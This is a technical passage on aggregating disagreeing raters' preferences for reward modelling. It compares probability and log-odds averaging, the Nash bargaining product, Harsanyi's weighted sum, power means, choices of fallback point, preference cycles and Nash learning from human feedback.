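In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects AI forecasts of future events. They grouped models that had answered the same questions, found the most accurate model in each group and tested whether pairs of weaker models could match it. The table gives the share of the 1,121 pairs that met each standard on the Brier score.

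| Rule | Matched or beat the group's best model | Came within 5% of it | Matched or beat both members of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Averaging log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Weighted sum of probabilities | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Weighted sum of log-odds | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

The two simple averages perform about equally well. With weights learned from separate questions, adding probabilities did far better than adding log-odds, but the weights didn't have to sum to one, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two means. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for example, turn two forecasts of 0.5 into 0.4 when applied to probabilities, but leave them at 0.5 when applied to log-odds. The weighted sum of probabilities can therefore correct a general tendency to overestimate, which may explain some of the gap.

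Other results point to small differences. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, ran one AI forecasting system five times on each of 400 ForecastBench questions. The runs often found different evidence online. Averaging their log-odds was slightly more accurate than averaging their probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on another system, compares the mean, the median and a mean that drops the highest and lowest of ten forecasts. All three methods had Brier scores between 0.1138 and 0.1142.

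### The case for averaging probabilities

If one expert gives an event a probability of 1% and another gives it 10%, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 5.5%. The corresponding odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, which is a probability of about 3.2%.

The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for 5.5%. Suppose one expert has taken all the available information into account, the other adds nothing, and you have no idea which is which, even after hearing their answers. Then the chance of the event is

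½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.055

This follows directly from the rules of probability, and under these assumptions no other answer is right.

The post's next objection is that one overconfident source can move an average of log-odds by any amount. If the first expert said one in a billion instead of 1%, the average probability would fall only from 5.5% to 5%, but averaging log-odds would give about one in 100,000. An honest calculation error is enough to cause this.

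The strength of someone's evidence depends on how far they have moved from the prior, which can differ from how far their answer is from 0.5. This is a problem for a common defence of log-odds, that nobody gives such an extreme answer without a good reason. In the post's example, two experts estimate the probability of a particular sequence of 20 coin tosses. One says about one in a million, as anyone would for a fair coin, and the other says 10%. Only the second expert claims to know something special, yet averaging log-odds gives about 0.03%, much closer to the first expert's answer.

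A better reply is that forecasters often hold different amounts of information, and that on many questions the best informed are further from 50%. For example, two forecasters might start at 50% with the same evidence. One learns nothing more, while the other sees further evidence and moves to 99%. The right combined forecast is then 99%, and averaging log-odds gets closer to it (91%) than averaging probabilities does (74.5%). A commenter on the post simulated a more realistic version, in which well-calibrated experts each look at a developing situation at a random time without knowing how late they are. Averaging log-odds did better over a wide range of settings, and its advantage grew as the situation became more volatile.

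Another exchange in the comments shows why neither mean is better in general. Nine people say a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. Averaging probabilities gives about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying, and averaging log-odds gives about one in 20 million. Now suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people work out the odds from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The ten estimates are the same as for the lottery ticket, but here the tenth person is the one to listen to.

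### What carries over to preference labels

In all these studies, the correct answer to each question eventually became known. Baron and colleagues' model assumes that a correct answer exists, known only to an omniscient arbiter. They measure each forecaster's error relative to the best probability that all the available information could support. If raters disagree about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, there is no correct answer, so neither a Brier score nor a log loss can show which mean is more accurate.

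A developer could use raters' own choices as the outcome by setting some labels aside, pooling the rest and checking which mean better predicts the missing ones. If the labels come from randomly chosen raters, this test is bound to favour averaging probabilities, because the chance that such a rater picks A is the average probability by definition. In the comparison example, predicting 0.522 has an expected Brier score of 0.250, and predicting 0.396 has one of 0.265. The test is fair if the developer wants to predict choices, but it can't show whether a system should give A or B.

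The argument about missing information doesn't apply to tastes either. If five forecasters start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each reach 60%, their combined evidence justifies about 88% confidence. But five raters who each like A slightly better than B, choosing it 60% of the time, still have only a slight preference as a group.

Extremising has a different effect in reward modelling. Multiplying the log-odds by a multiplies every difference in reward by a, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing the KL penalty τ by a. The ranking of responses doesn't change, but the policy moves further towards the top-ranked ones. A developer who wants that shift can lower τ instead. So if averaging log-odds does better on Metaculus mostly because its forecasts are more confident, that is a poor reason to use it to choose between A and B when the two means rank them differently.

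Baron and colleagues' point about the ends of the scale is useful for combining one rater's repeated judgments of the same preference. Someone asked twice how likely they are to prefer A might say 0.985 one day and 0.549 the next. If their taste hasn't changed and the errors are symmetric in log-odds, averaging the log-odds gives a better estimate of their preference than averaging the probabilities. This reasoning doesn't extend to two raters who give those answers, because they may differ in taste.

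The forecasting evidence applies when raters judge something checkable, such as whether a response names the right president, whether a quotation is genuine or whether a piece of code will pass its tests. But raters work under different conditions from Metaculus forecasters. The Metaculus questions typically had dozens of forecasters each, who could revise their answers and see how their earlier forecasts had turned out. A rater usually judges an item once, often alone. Some raters will be careful and too cautious, like the forecasters in the human studies, and others will be confidently wrong, like Douven's models.

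A developer can measure the raters' accuracy by mixing in questions with known answers. If the comparison example were about a fact, the choice of mean would decide the answer, and the fifth rater's record on such questions would be a better guide to that choice than any general rule about means. Learning weights from past questions also helped both rules in the study by Peng and colleagues. With only a few test questions per rater, though, the estimated weights would be very noisy, and equal weights might do just as well.

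Many comparisons mix disagreements about fact with disagreements about preference. A rater may prefer the shorter of two answers, notice that it contains a mistake, and give a single label that reflects both. If the developer asked separately whether each answer is accurate, they could pool those ratings by whichever rule scores best on questions whose answers have been checked. They would still need other grounds for choosing how to pool preferences about length.

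## What does multiplying utilities add to the choice?

When raters want different things, a developer needs a reason other than accuracy for choosing how to combine their preferences. Nash's bargaining theory bases the choice on terms that people with conflicting wishes might agree to. It multiplies the raters' utilities, each measured from a fallback point, which is the outcome if they fail to agree. This removes the need to compare one rater's scale with another's, but only if the developer can find a suitable fallback point.

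### Nash's axioms

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can gain by cooperating but disagree about how. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility function, in which a gamble's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A person's choices among gambles determine these utilities except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale.

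Each available outcome gives the two people a pair of utilities, which Nash plots as a point on a graph. Together these points form the bargaining set. Because gambles count as outcomes, the set also contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash gives both people a utility of zero at the fallback point, where they fail to cooperate. He then places four requirements on the agreement, though he builds the last into his definition of utility instead of listing it:

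- No other available outcome is better for both people.
- If swapping the two people leaves the set unchanged, they get equal utility.
- If some outcomes become unavailable but the agreed one remains, the agreement stays the same. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Measuring one person's utility in different units changes nothing.

Only the rule that picks the outcome with the highest product of utilities satisfies all four requirements. To see why, choose units in which that outcome gives each person 1. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, moving slightly towards it from (1, 1) would raise the product above 1, because near that point the product grows at the same rate as the sum. The whole set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities add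 up to 2. If every point in the square were available, the first two requirements would leave only (1, 1). The actual set lies within the square and contains (1, 1), so independence makes that point the agreement there too.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Maximizing the product of their gains has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which gains Bill 12 and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so including it lowers the total gain from 18 to 17 but raises the product from 56 to 60. If Jack's utilities were all ten times larger, maximizing the product would give the same swap, but maximizing the sum would have Bill give away all five of his goods and get back at most the pen, leaving him worse off than with no trade.

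Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, extended the product to rank alternatives for whole societies. They measure everyone's gains from an "origin", which they define as one of the worst states for all individuals. This origin may be far worse than Nash's fallback, which is what happens without an agreement.

Nash wanted to know what two rational bargainers should expect to get, and he justified symmetry by assuming equal bargaining skill. Raters don't bargain with one another, so in reward modelling his axioms have to be justified as requirements of fairness. People most often dispute independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced this axiom and obtained a different unique solution, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained.

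### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi started from similar utilities and arrived at addition. Mongin (1994) states the 1955 version, known as the Aggregation Theorem. It assumes that each individual has a VNM utility function, that a moral observer who judges for the group has one too, and that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. The observer's utility must then be

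u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

where the a's are weights and b is a constant. The indifference condition means that the observer's utility depends only on the list of individual utilities. Both the observer's utility and the individual ones average over gambles, and only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves such averages. The Nash product does not preserve them, since it can rank a coin flip between two outcomes above both.

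Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. To justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF, Aouad and colleagues cite a version that also requires the group to treat users symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. But equal weights are meaningful only if one unit of utility is worth the same to everyone. Harsanyi's sum therefore requires comparing utilities between people, while Nash's product does not.

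The philosopher Jake Nebel describes another view, due to John Broome, on which the theorem itself shows how to compare people's well-being. On this view, judging that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another already compares their well-being, and the weights record such judgments. Even if this view is right, a developer still has to make those judgments before finding the weights.

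Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) discuss a deeper criticism by Amartya Sen, who thought Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social ethics. A VNM utility function describes choices among gambles but may not measure how well off someone is. If it doesn't, a sum of such utilities isn't a sum of well-being, and the theorems don't establish utilitarianism. Mongin argued in 1994 that at least one of Sen's main objections had been answered.

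Reward models are further removed from Harsanyi's setting because they learn from choices between responses, not among gambles. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds of choosing one over the other, so raters who choose more consistently have larger reward gaps and more weight in the mean. These raters may care more, or they may only be paying closer attention. Nothing in Harsanyi's axioms supports using consistency as the common unit for comparing raters' utilities.

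Nash's product avoids that comparison, but it gives less to more risk-averse parties, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Suppose two people divide £90 and get nothing if they disagree. If one person's utility is the amount of money and the other's is its square root, maximising the product gives the second, more risk-averse person only £30.

### Harsh and generous raters

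Suppose the fifth rater in the rating example used a narrower or wider part of the scale, so that both of their scores were halved or doubled, while everyone's fallback stayed at zero.

| Fifth rater's scores for A and B | Mean for A | Mean for B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 4 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 648 | 1,024 |
| 1 and 8 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1,296 | 2,048 |
| 2 and 16 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 2,592 | 4,096 |

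The mean switches from favouring A to favouring B once the fifth rater's scores grow by about 15%. The product favours B by the same ratio however much those scores grow, because multiplying one rater's scores by a constant multiplies each option's product by that constant. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves this for a version in which the fallback is a person's average utility over all the options. That average grows by the same factor as the person's other utilities, so the person's gain over it does too.

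A harsh rater might instead take two points off every score. This also makes no difference as long as the same rater scored the fallback, because subtracting the fallback's score cancels the two points.

The product doesn't distinguish a rater who uses large numbers from one who has more at stake. If the fifth rater's gains were actually 2 and 16 instead of 1 and 8, the product would still favor the same response. It does reflect intensity within each rater's own judgments, because the choice depends on how many times larger the rater's gain from B is than the gain from A.

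### Moving the zero

Adding 10 to every rating in the example leaves each rater's preferences unchanged and raises both means by 10. If the fallback stays at zero, the products become 16⁴ × 11 = 720,896 for A and 14⁴ × 18 = 691,488 for B, so the winner changes from B to A. Adding about 3.2 is enough to change the winner.

The reason is that adding a constant brings the ratios between scores closer to 1. If the constant C is large,

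(C + u₁) × (C + u₂) × … × (C + uₙ) ≈ Cⁿ + Cⁿ⁻¹ × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

so the response with the highest sum wins, as it does under the mean. The product's main strength disappears too. If the fifth rater's original scores doubled before everyone's scores went up by 10, the products would be 786,432 for A and 998,816 for B, and B would win again.

None of this happens if the fallback is an outcome that raters have scored, because adding 10 to all their scores also raises the fallback's score by 10. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) takes this approach and argues that the fallback adds no significant assumption, since giving a utility to "a sort of null action" is much like giving one to any other action. That addresses how to measure the fallback, but someone still has to choose which null action to use, and raters may feel very differently about two candidates.

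### From the sum to the minimum

The sum and the product belong to a family called power means. For utilities measured from the fallback, the power mean of order p is

M = ( (u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, and as p goes to minus infinity it approaches the lowest utility among the raters. Moulin (2002) identifies these three as the most important ways of ranking outcomes by people's utilities.

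A small increase in one rater's utility u raises the power mean in proportion to u^(p−1). In the rating example, response A has a utility of 6 for four raters and 1 for the fifth, so a small increase for the fifth rater raises the mean 6^(1−p) times as much as the same increase for any one of the others.

| Rule | Order p | A | B | Fifth rater's marginal weight at A, relative to each other rater |
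|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 36 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 1 | 4 | All the weight |

A wins only if p is above about 0.55. Under the product, a rater's weight is 1/u, where u is the rater's utility measured from the fallback, so the weight grows without limit as that utility approaches the fallback. This weighting also makes the scale of a rater's numbers irrelevant, because doubling them doubles that rater's gains and halves the weight on them.

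*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) justifies the family, for p up to 1, by six axioms from Moulin. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, and another requires that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leave the choice unchanged. Only with the product does the choice also stay the same when each person's utility is multiplied by a different number. A developer who chooses any other member of the family, including the minimum, therefore has to put all the raters' utilities on a common scale first.

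Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, point out that the shortcut of multiplying separately trained policies no longer works when p is not 1. They replace the problem with a series of weighted sums, adjusting the weights at each step, so that the shortcut works within each step.

### The difference from geometric pooling

Both the Nash product and the geometric mean of odds turn multiplication into the addition of logarithms, but they take logarithms of different things. Ranking responses by the Nash product is the same as ranking them by

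log(u₁ − d₁) + log(u₂ − d₂) + … + log(uₙ − dₙ)

whereas geometric pooling ranks them by the sum of rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. If the rewards serve as utilities with a fallback of zero, raising one rater's reward from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the Nash expression, and raising it from 8 to 9 adds only 0.12. Each change adds 1 to the sum of rewards.

The two rules therefore protect objectors in different situations. Under geometric pooling, a rater strongly influences the choice when they see a large gap between two responses, regardless of how satisfied they would be with either, whereas under the Nash product this happens when one of the responses would leave them close to the fallback.

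Multiplying utilities leads to the same choice as averaging rewards if each rater's utility is exp(r), where r is the reward, and the fallback's utility is zero, because the product of the exponentials is the exponential of the sum. But then a response that leads by two points of reward is worth 7.4 times as much to the rater, and preference data give no reason to believe that. Park and colleagues study power means of exponentiated rewards, which use this scale, so the order-zero case is the mean reward rather than the Nash product of rewards.

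### Not knowing who you are

Garrabrant's essay series *Geometric Rationality* (2022) defends multiplying utilities with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which you choose for a group without knowing which member you are. A utilitarian maximises the average utility over the people you might be, and an egalitarian maximises the utility of the worst-off person.

Maximizing the sum of people's utilities and maximizing the minimum both need a common scale, and a bad choice of scale can ruin either. Under the sum, Cookie Monster can claim almost all the resources by getting a vast amount of utility from each cookie. Oscar the Grouch can do the same under the minimum, because his utility never rises much above zero whatever anyone does. Garrabrant has some idea of how to weight people (by the chance of being each of them) and where to put the zero (at some achievable default), but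 no idea how to set the scales.

He proposes finding scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree. He starts with the Nash solution, the policy that maximises the average logarithm of people's expected utility, and rescales each person's utility so that this policy gives everyone exactly 1. No other policy can then have an average above 1. If one did, shifting slightly towards it would also raise the average logarithm, since log u grows at the same rate as u when u is 1. Since the lowest utility cannot exceed the average, no policy can give the worst-off person more than 1 either. The utilitarian and the egalitarian therefore both accept the Nash solution.

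The agreement gives the Nash solution only limited support, because the scales are derived from that solution. In the rating example, if the model can randomize between A and B, the Nash solution gives A 51% of the time, and the first four raters average 5.03 while the fifth averages 4.4. Dividing each rater's scores by that rater's average gives A and B the same total. Adding a third response could change the solution, and therefore the scales, without changing how anyone feels about A and B. The argument does show that someone with no independent way of comparing different people's utilities can adopt the product without having to side with the utilitarian or the egalitarian.

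Harsanyi used the same thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes him as holding that rational impersonal preferences define a welfare function equal to the arithmetic mean of everyone's utilities. If you could be anyone with equal probability, your identity is one more uncertain fact, and expected utility theory averages over uncertain facts arithmetically. Garrabrant averages arithmetically over what might happen in the world but geometrically over who you might be. He accepts that this departs from expected utility theory, and one of his essays is titled "Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational". His strongest reason for the different treatment is that different people's utilities may not share a scale, as one person's do. Someone who believes that everyone's utilities are on the same scale has little reason to follow him.

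The argument also assumes that utility has a zero point and that everyone can be above it at once. Garrabrant recommends the geometric approach for "natural features" of the world. An amount of money, for example, has an obvious zero, but satisfaction with a chatbot's answer does not. Even if no answer counted as zero, some answers would fall below it.

### What should a language model fall back on?

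Garrido-Merchán observes that designers usually leave the fallback implicit. For a language model, the main candidates are the worst response it could give, the answer it would give before training on feedback, and a refusal. The table applies several fallbacks to the rating example without changing the raters' scores for A and B.

| Fallback | Product for A | Product for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
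| A response that everyone rates 0 | 1,296 | 2,048 | B |
| A response that everyone rates −10 | 720,896 | 691,488 | A |
| Whichever of A and B each rater likes less | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Response A | 0 | Four raters lose | A stays |
| Response B | One rater loses | 0 | B stays |
| A refusal that raters 1 to 4 rate 3 and rater 5 rates 0 | 81 | 8 | A |
| The same refusal, but rater 5 rates it 2 | One rater loses | 6 | B |

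In March 2024, Zhong and colleagues made an early proposal for multiplying utilities in RLHF. Their method fits a separate reward for each party, shifts it so that the party's lowest-rated response to the prompt scores zero, and maximises the product of the shifted rewards. To guard against errors in the fitted rewards, it evaluates each policy using the least favourable rewards that are consistent with the data.

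In the motivating example, two equal groups have opposite favourites, but both like a third response almost as much as their own. Pooled comparisons can hide that compromise, which is a good reason to fit separate rewards. Once the rewards are known, though, both the product and the mean would pick the compromise, so the example gives no reason to prefer the product.

The worst response is easy to compute as a fallback, and no response can leave a rater below it. But it depends on which responses count as possible. With only A and B on the list, every product is zero. Adding a response that everyone rates 0 makes B win, and adding one that everyone rates −10 makes A win, although no sensible developer would deploy either added response. Nash's independence axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies only when the fallback stays fixed. Language models can produce almost unlimited nonsense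 and abuse, so the worst response is likely to be very bad, which makes the product rank responses more like the mean does.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, a later version of the paper, no longer uses the worst response. Instead, it adds the same constant to every party's reward, large enough to keep all the values positive, and acknowledges that a different constant may lead to a different policy. This is another form of the "add 10" problem. Because the constant doesn't change with a party's scale, the rule also no longer treats harsh and generous raters alike.

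The original version multiplies the parties' gains within each prompt and then averages over prompts, while the later version averages each party's reward over prompts and then multiplies. Suppose the model can give two parties either 9 and 1 or 4 and 4 on one prompt, and either 1 and 9 or 4 and 4 on another. Multiplying within prompts picks 4 and 4 both times. Averaging first picks 9 and 1 on the first prompt and 1 and 9 on the second, so each party averages 5. That is better for both parties as long as the same people receive both answers.

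Zhong and colleagues mention a reference policy as an alternative zero. The base model's answer is the closest match to what Nash meant, since users would get it if training changed nothing. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which studies fairness between groups, similarly uses a baseline predictor's performance as the fallback, but then applies Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. The drawback is that the base model's answer is hard to replace. Moving from A to B hurts four raters and moving from B to A hurts one, so the rule keeps whichever answer the model already gives. All improvements are therefore measured against the base model's answer, including any bias in it.

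Xiong and Singh soften this by giving the base policy the same constant expected reward C on every objective. Zero then lies C points below the base policy, so the expected reward on an objective can fall a little in training without ruling out the new policy. A large C brings every rule in the power-mean family closer to the arithmetic mean, while a small C brings the product closer to giving a veto to anyone who would lose.

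A refusal is a more natural "no agreement" outcome, because the model can always refuse and raters know what a refusal means. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a similar option, "I don't know", for a different purpose. It sets that option's reward to zero so that the other rewards can no longer all shift by an arbitrary constant. Economists have long done the same in models of individual choice. According to *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they often set the payoff of doing nothing, the status quo or an outside option to zero, and medical applications can measure rewards against standard care.

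The effect of refusal depends on the prompt. If someone asks for a recipe, nearly every answer beats a refusal by a wide margin, and the product will behave much like the mean. If someone asks for help with something dangerous, many raters may prefer a refusal to any answer, and even one such rater can block every answer. In the last two rows of the table, raising the fifth rater's score for a refusal from 0 to 2 is enough to change the result from A to B, because that rater then prefers a refusal to A. Some developers would welcome that veto on dangerous requests, but few would want it on a harmless question, such as one about necklaces.

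A developer who uses a refusal as the zero also has to measure how much each rater prefers an answer to the refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in utility is 4.6 if the rater picks the answer 99% of the time and 6.9 at 99.9%. Telling these apart would take hundreds of comparisons from the same rater, nearly all with the same result. Asking raters to score the refusal alongside the other responses would take much less work, but it relies on their scores being proportional to what they gain.

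## Which rules yield a single coherent reward?

Pooled comparisons are coherent if one score per response can reproduce them all. Averaging rewards always gives coherent comparisons, but averaging probabilities often doesn't. The Nash product gives coherent comparisons between single responses but not between policies, because it can rank a mixture of two responses above either one alone.

### Testing for coherence

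Let W(y, z) be the group's log-odds of preferring response y to response z. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the comparisons are coherent if some score r satisfies

W(y, z) = r(y) − r(z)

for every pair. The differences then cancel around any loop of three responses:

W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A) = 0

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, call the left side the cycle sum. A single score fits only if every cycle sum is zero. In that case, we can construct one by choosing any response z₀ and setting r(y) = W(y, z₀). The loop through y, z and z₀ then gives W(y, z) = W(y, z₀) − W(z, z₀), which is r(y) − r(z).

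A Bradley–Terry rater has a reward for each response, so that rater's log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. Averaging the raters' log-odds also averages these sums, so the group's sums are zero too. The group's log-odds are therefore coherent however much the raters disagree, and the score for each response is its mean reward. The log-odds remain coherent if some raters get more weight than others.

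Averaging probabilities has no such guarantee, even when all the raters rank the responses in the same order. Suppose one rater gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 8, 4 and 0. The average probability of preferring A to B is 0.857, and so is that of preferring B to C. Each corresponds to log-odds of 1.79, so a single score would need a gap of 3.57 between A and C. But the average probability of preferring A to C is 0.940, which implies a gap of only 2.76. Here the best-fitting scores keep the raters' ranking but get the sizes of the gaps wrong, predicting 0.835 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.962 for A against C.

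### A cycle

With more disagreement, the ranking can fail as well. Three raters give these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B by three points, so each picks A with probability 0.953. Rater 2 prefers B by six points and picks A with probability 0.002. The average probability is 0.636, so the group prefers A to B. By the same arithmetic, it prefers B to C and C to A, also with probability 0.636. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle with a cycle sum of 1.67, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons.

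Averaging rewards gives a three-way tie, because rater 2's six points cancel the three points from each of the others. Ordinary training also gives a tie, because all three responses have the same Borda score. The fitted rewards are therefore equal and predict 0.5 for every pair. The log loss is 0.693 per comparison, against 0.656 for a model that predicted the true averages. More labels or a larger reward model can't remove this difference.

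Whether this matters depends on the developer's goal. A prediction of 0.5 is wrong if the goal is to predict a random rater's choice. If the goal is to rank the responses, a tie is reasonable because each response is one rater's first choice, another's second and the remaining rater's last.

### Dropping the single score

A developer can also keep the averaged comparisons and give up the score. Social choice theorists do this with maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses such that a random rater is at least as likely to prefer a response drawn from it as one drawn from any other distribution. In the cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. When one response beats every other, the lottery always picks it.

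In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. They then set up a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its answer is preferred. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither could increase its payoff by changing alone.

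The Nash equilibrium and the Nash bargaining product are different ideas, both named after John Nash. Nash learning finds the equilibrium of a game between policies, not raters, without multiplying anyone's utilities. The two methods can choose different answers. In the rating example, if the scores are Bradley–Terry rewards, A wins 70% of comparisons on average, so Nash learning produces a policy that always answers A, even though the Nash product of the scores is highest for B.

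Nash learning is therefore still a way of averaging probabilities. In the comparison example it picks A every time, as ordinary training does.

The equilibrium of a preference model has the clearest advantage over a fitted reward when preferences are close to a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose averaged preferences form a cycle, with each response beating another about two thirds of the time. Suppose the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. A fitted reward scores one response slightly higher than the others, and a policy trained on it without a KL penalty produces only that response. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the policy switches completely to a different response. The equilibrium probabilities barely change, from 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%. A preference model also depends much less than a reward on which responses the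 dataset contains, because it estimates the preference between each pair directly.

### The guarantee for Nash learning

Nash learning achieves K, the best distortion that any rule can guarantee from one comparison per rater. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof. For a rater who gets d more utility from one response than from another, the probability of choosing it minus the probability of rejecting it is

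m(d) = 2σ(βd) − 1

Between d = 0 and d = 1, this curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope β/2. It lies above the straight line joining its endpoints, which has slope s = m(1). These two bounds imply that, for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

m(u − v) ≤ (β/2) × u − s × v

Now let u be a rater's utility from the maximal lottery's response and v the same rater's utility from the response of the best possible policy. Average both sides over raters and responses. The left side becomes the lottery's margin over the best policy, which cannot be negative because nothing beats the lottery. So

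s × (best average utility) ≤ (β/2) × (lottery's average utility)

and the distortion is at most (β/2)/s, which is K.

The argument still holds if both policies have to stay within a set KL divergence of the starting model. Gölz and colleagues show that the guarantee for Nash learning holds for any starting model, any permitted divergence and any way of pairing responses in the dataset. By contrast, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed β, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

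The guarantee covers average utility across the whole population, so a particular group can still do badly. Brodkey and colleagues extend it to many overlapping groups by letting the policy's answers depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This approach helps only if users' groups are known and the developer is willing to give different people different answers.

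### Multiplying over responses or over policies

The Nash product gives each response one number, so ranking individual responses by it cannot produce a cycle, and its logarithm can serve as the reward. A developer can instead multiply the utilities that raters expect from the policy as a whole.

Suppose two raters each value only one response, and the fallback is zero.

| Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Product |
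|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The product is higher for the mixture than for either pure policy. Rewards assigned to individual responses can't reproduce this ranking, because the mixture's expected reward is always halfway between R(A) and R(B) and so can't exceed both. If R(A) and R(B) are equal, all three policies tie. With a KL penalty, equal rewards leave the starting model unchanged, so a model that initially answered A 90% of the time would still do so after training.

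A developer can still train towards the mixture with a reward that changes as the policy changes. The slope of the logarithm of the product gives each response the reward

u₁(y)/U₁ + u₂(y)/U₂

where uᵢ(y) is rater i's utility from the response and Uᵢ is what rater i currently expects from the policy. If the policy answers A 90% of the time, A earns 1.1 and B earns 10, which pushes the policy towards B. At an even split both earn 2 and the push stops. Xiong and Singh's method of repeatedly adjusting a weighted sum is based on the same principle. The final rewards are useless on their own, though, since they only say that A and B are equally good.

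Maximal lotteries can also mix responses, but for a different reason. If 60 raters value only A and 40 value only B, a maximal lottery always picks A, because A wins most comparisons. The product over policies picks A 60% of the time and B 40%.

### The independence axiom

Preferring a mixture to every option in it conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer B to A, you should also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise B" to "C with probability p, otherwise A". Both gambles give C with the same probability, so C shouldn't affect the choice.

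Garrabrant, who defends multiplying utilities, rejects the axiom and gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob has a stronger preference for Boston, and he also has an 80% chance of getting a job in California that he would love.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |
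| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 19.7 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston. But California is likely, and Bob already does so well in the plan as a whole that they plan on Atlanta if the job falls through.

The standard objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Once the job has fallen through, only Atlanta and Boston remain, and the couple would normally pay a little to switch to Boston, undoing their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't pay, because they agreed to Atlanta as part of a fair bargain that gave Bob a good chance of California, and they still count that chance after losing it.

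Critics answer that Bob and Alice could both do better with an insurance contract, under which they move to Boston if the job falls through and Bob compensates Alice. Garrabrant accepts that if people can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. His argument is for situations where they can't, which include raters who never meet.

A more basic objection to the product is that only a weighted sum meets the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. On this view, the product may be a sensible way to settle disputes, but it doesn't describe what a group prefers. Garrabrant thinks a couple can have preferences just as a person can, and that a concern for fairness across possible outcomes is reasonable.

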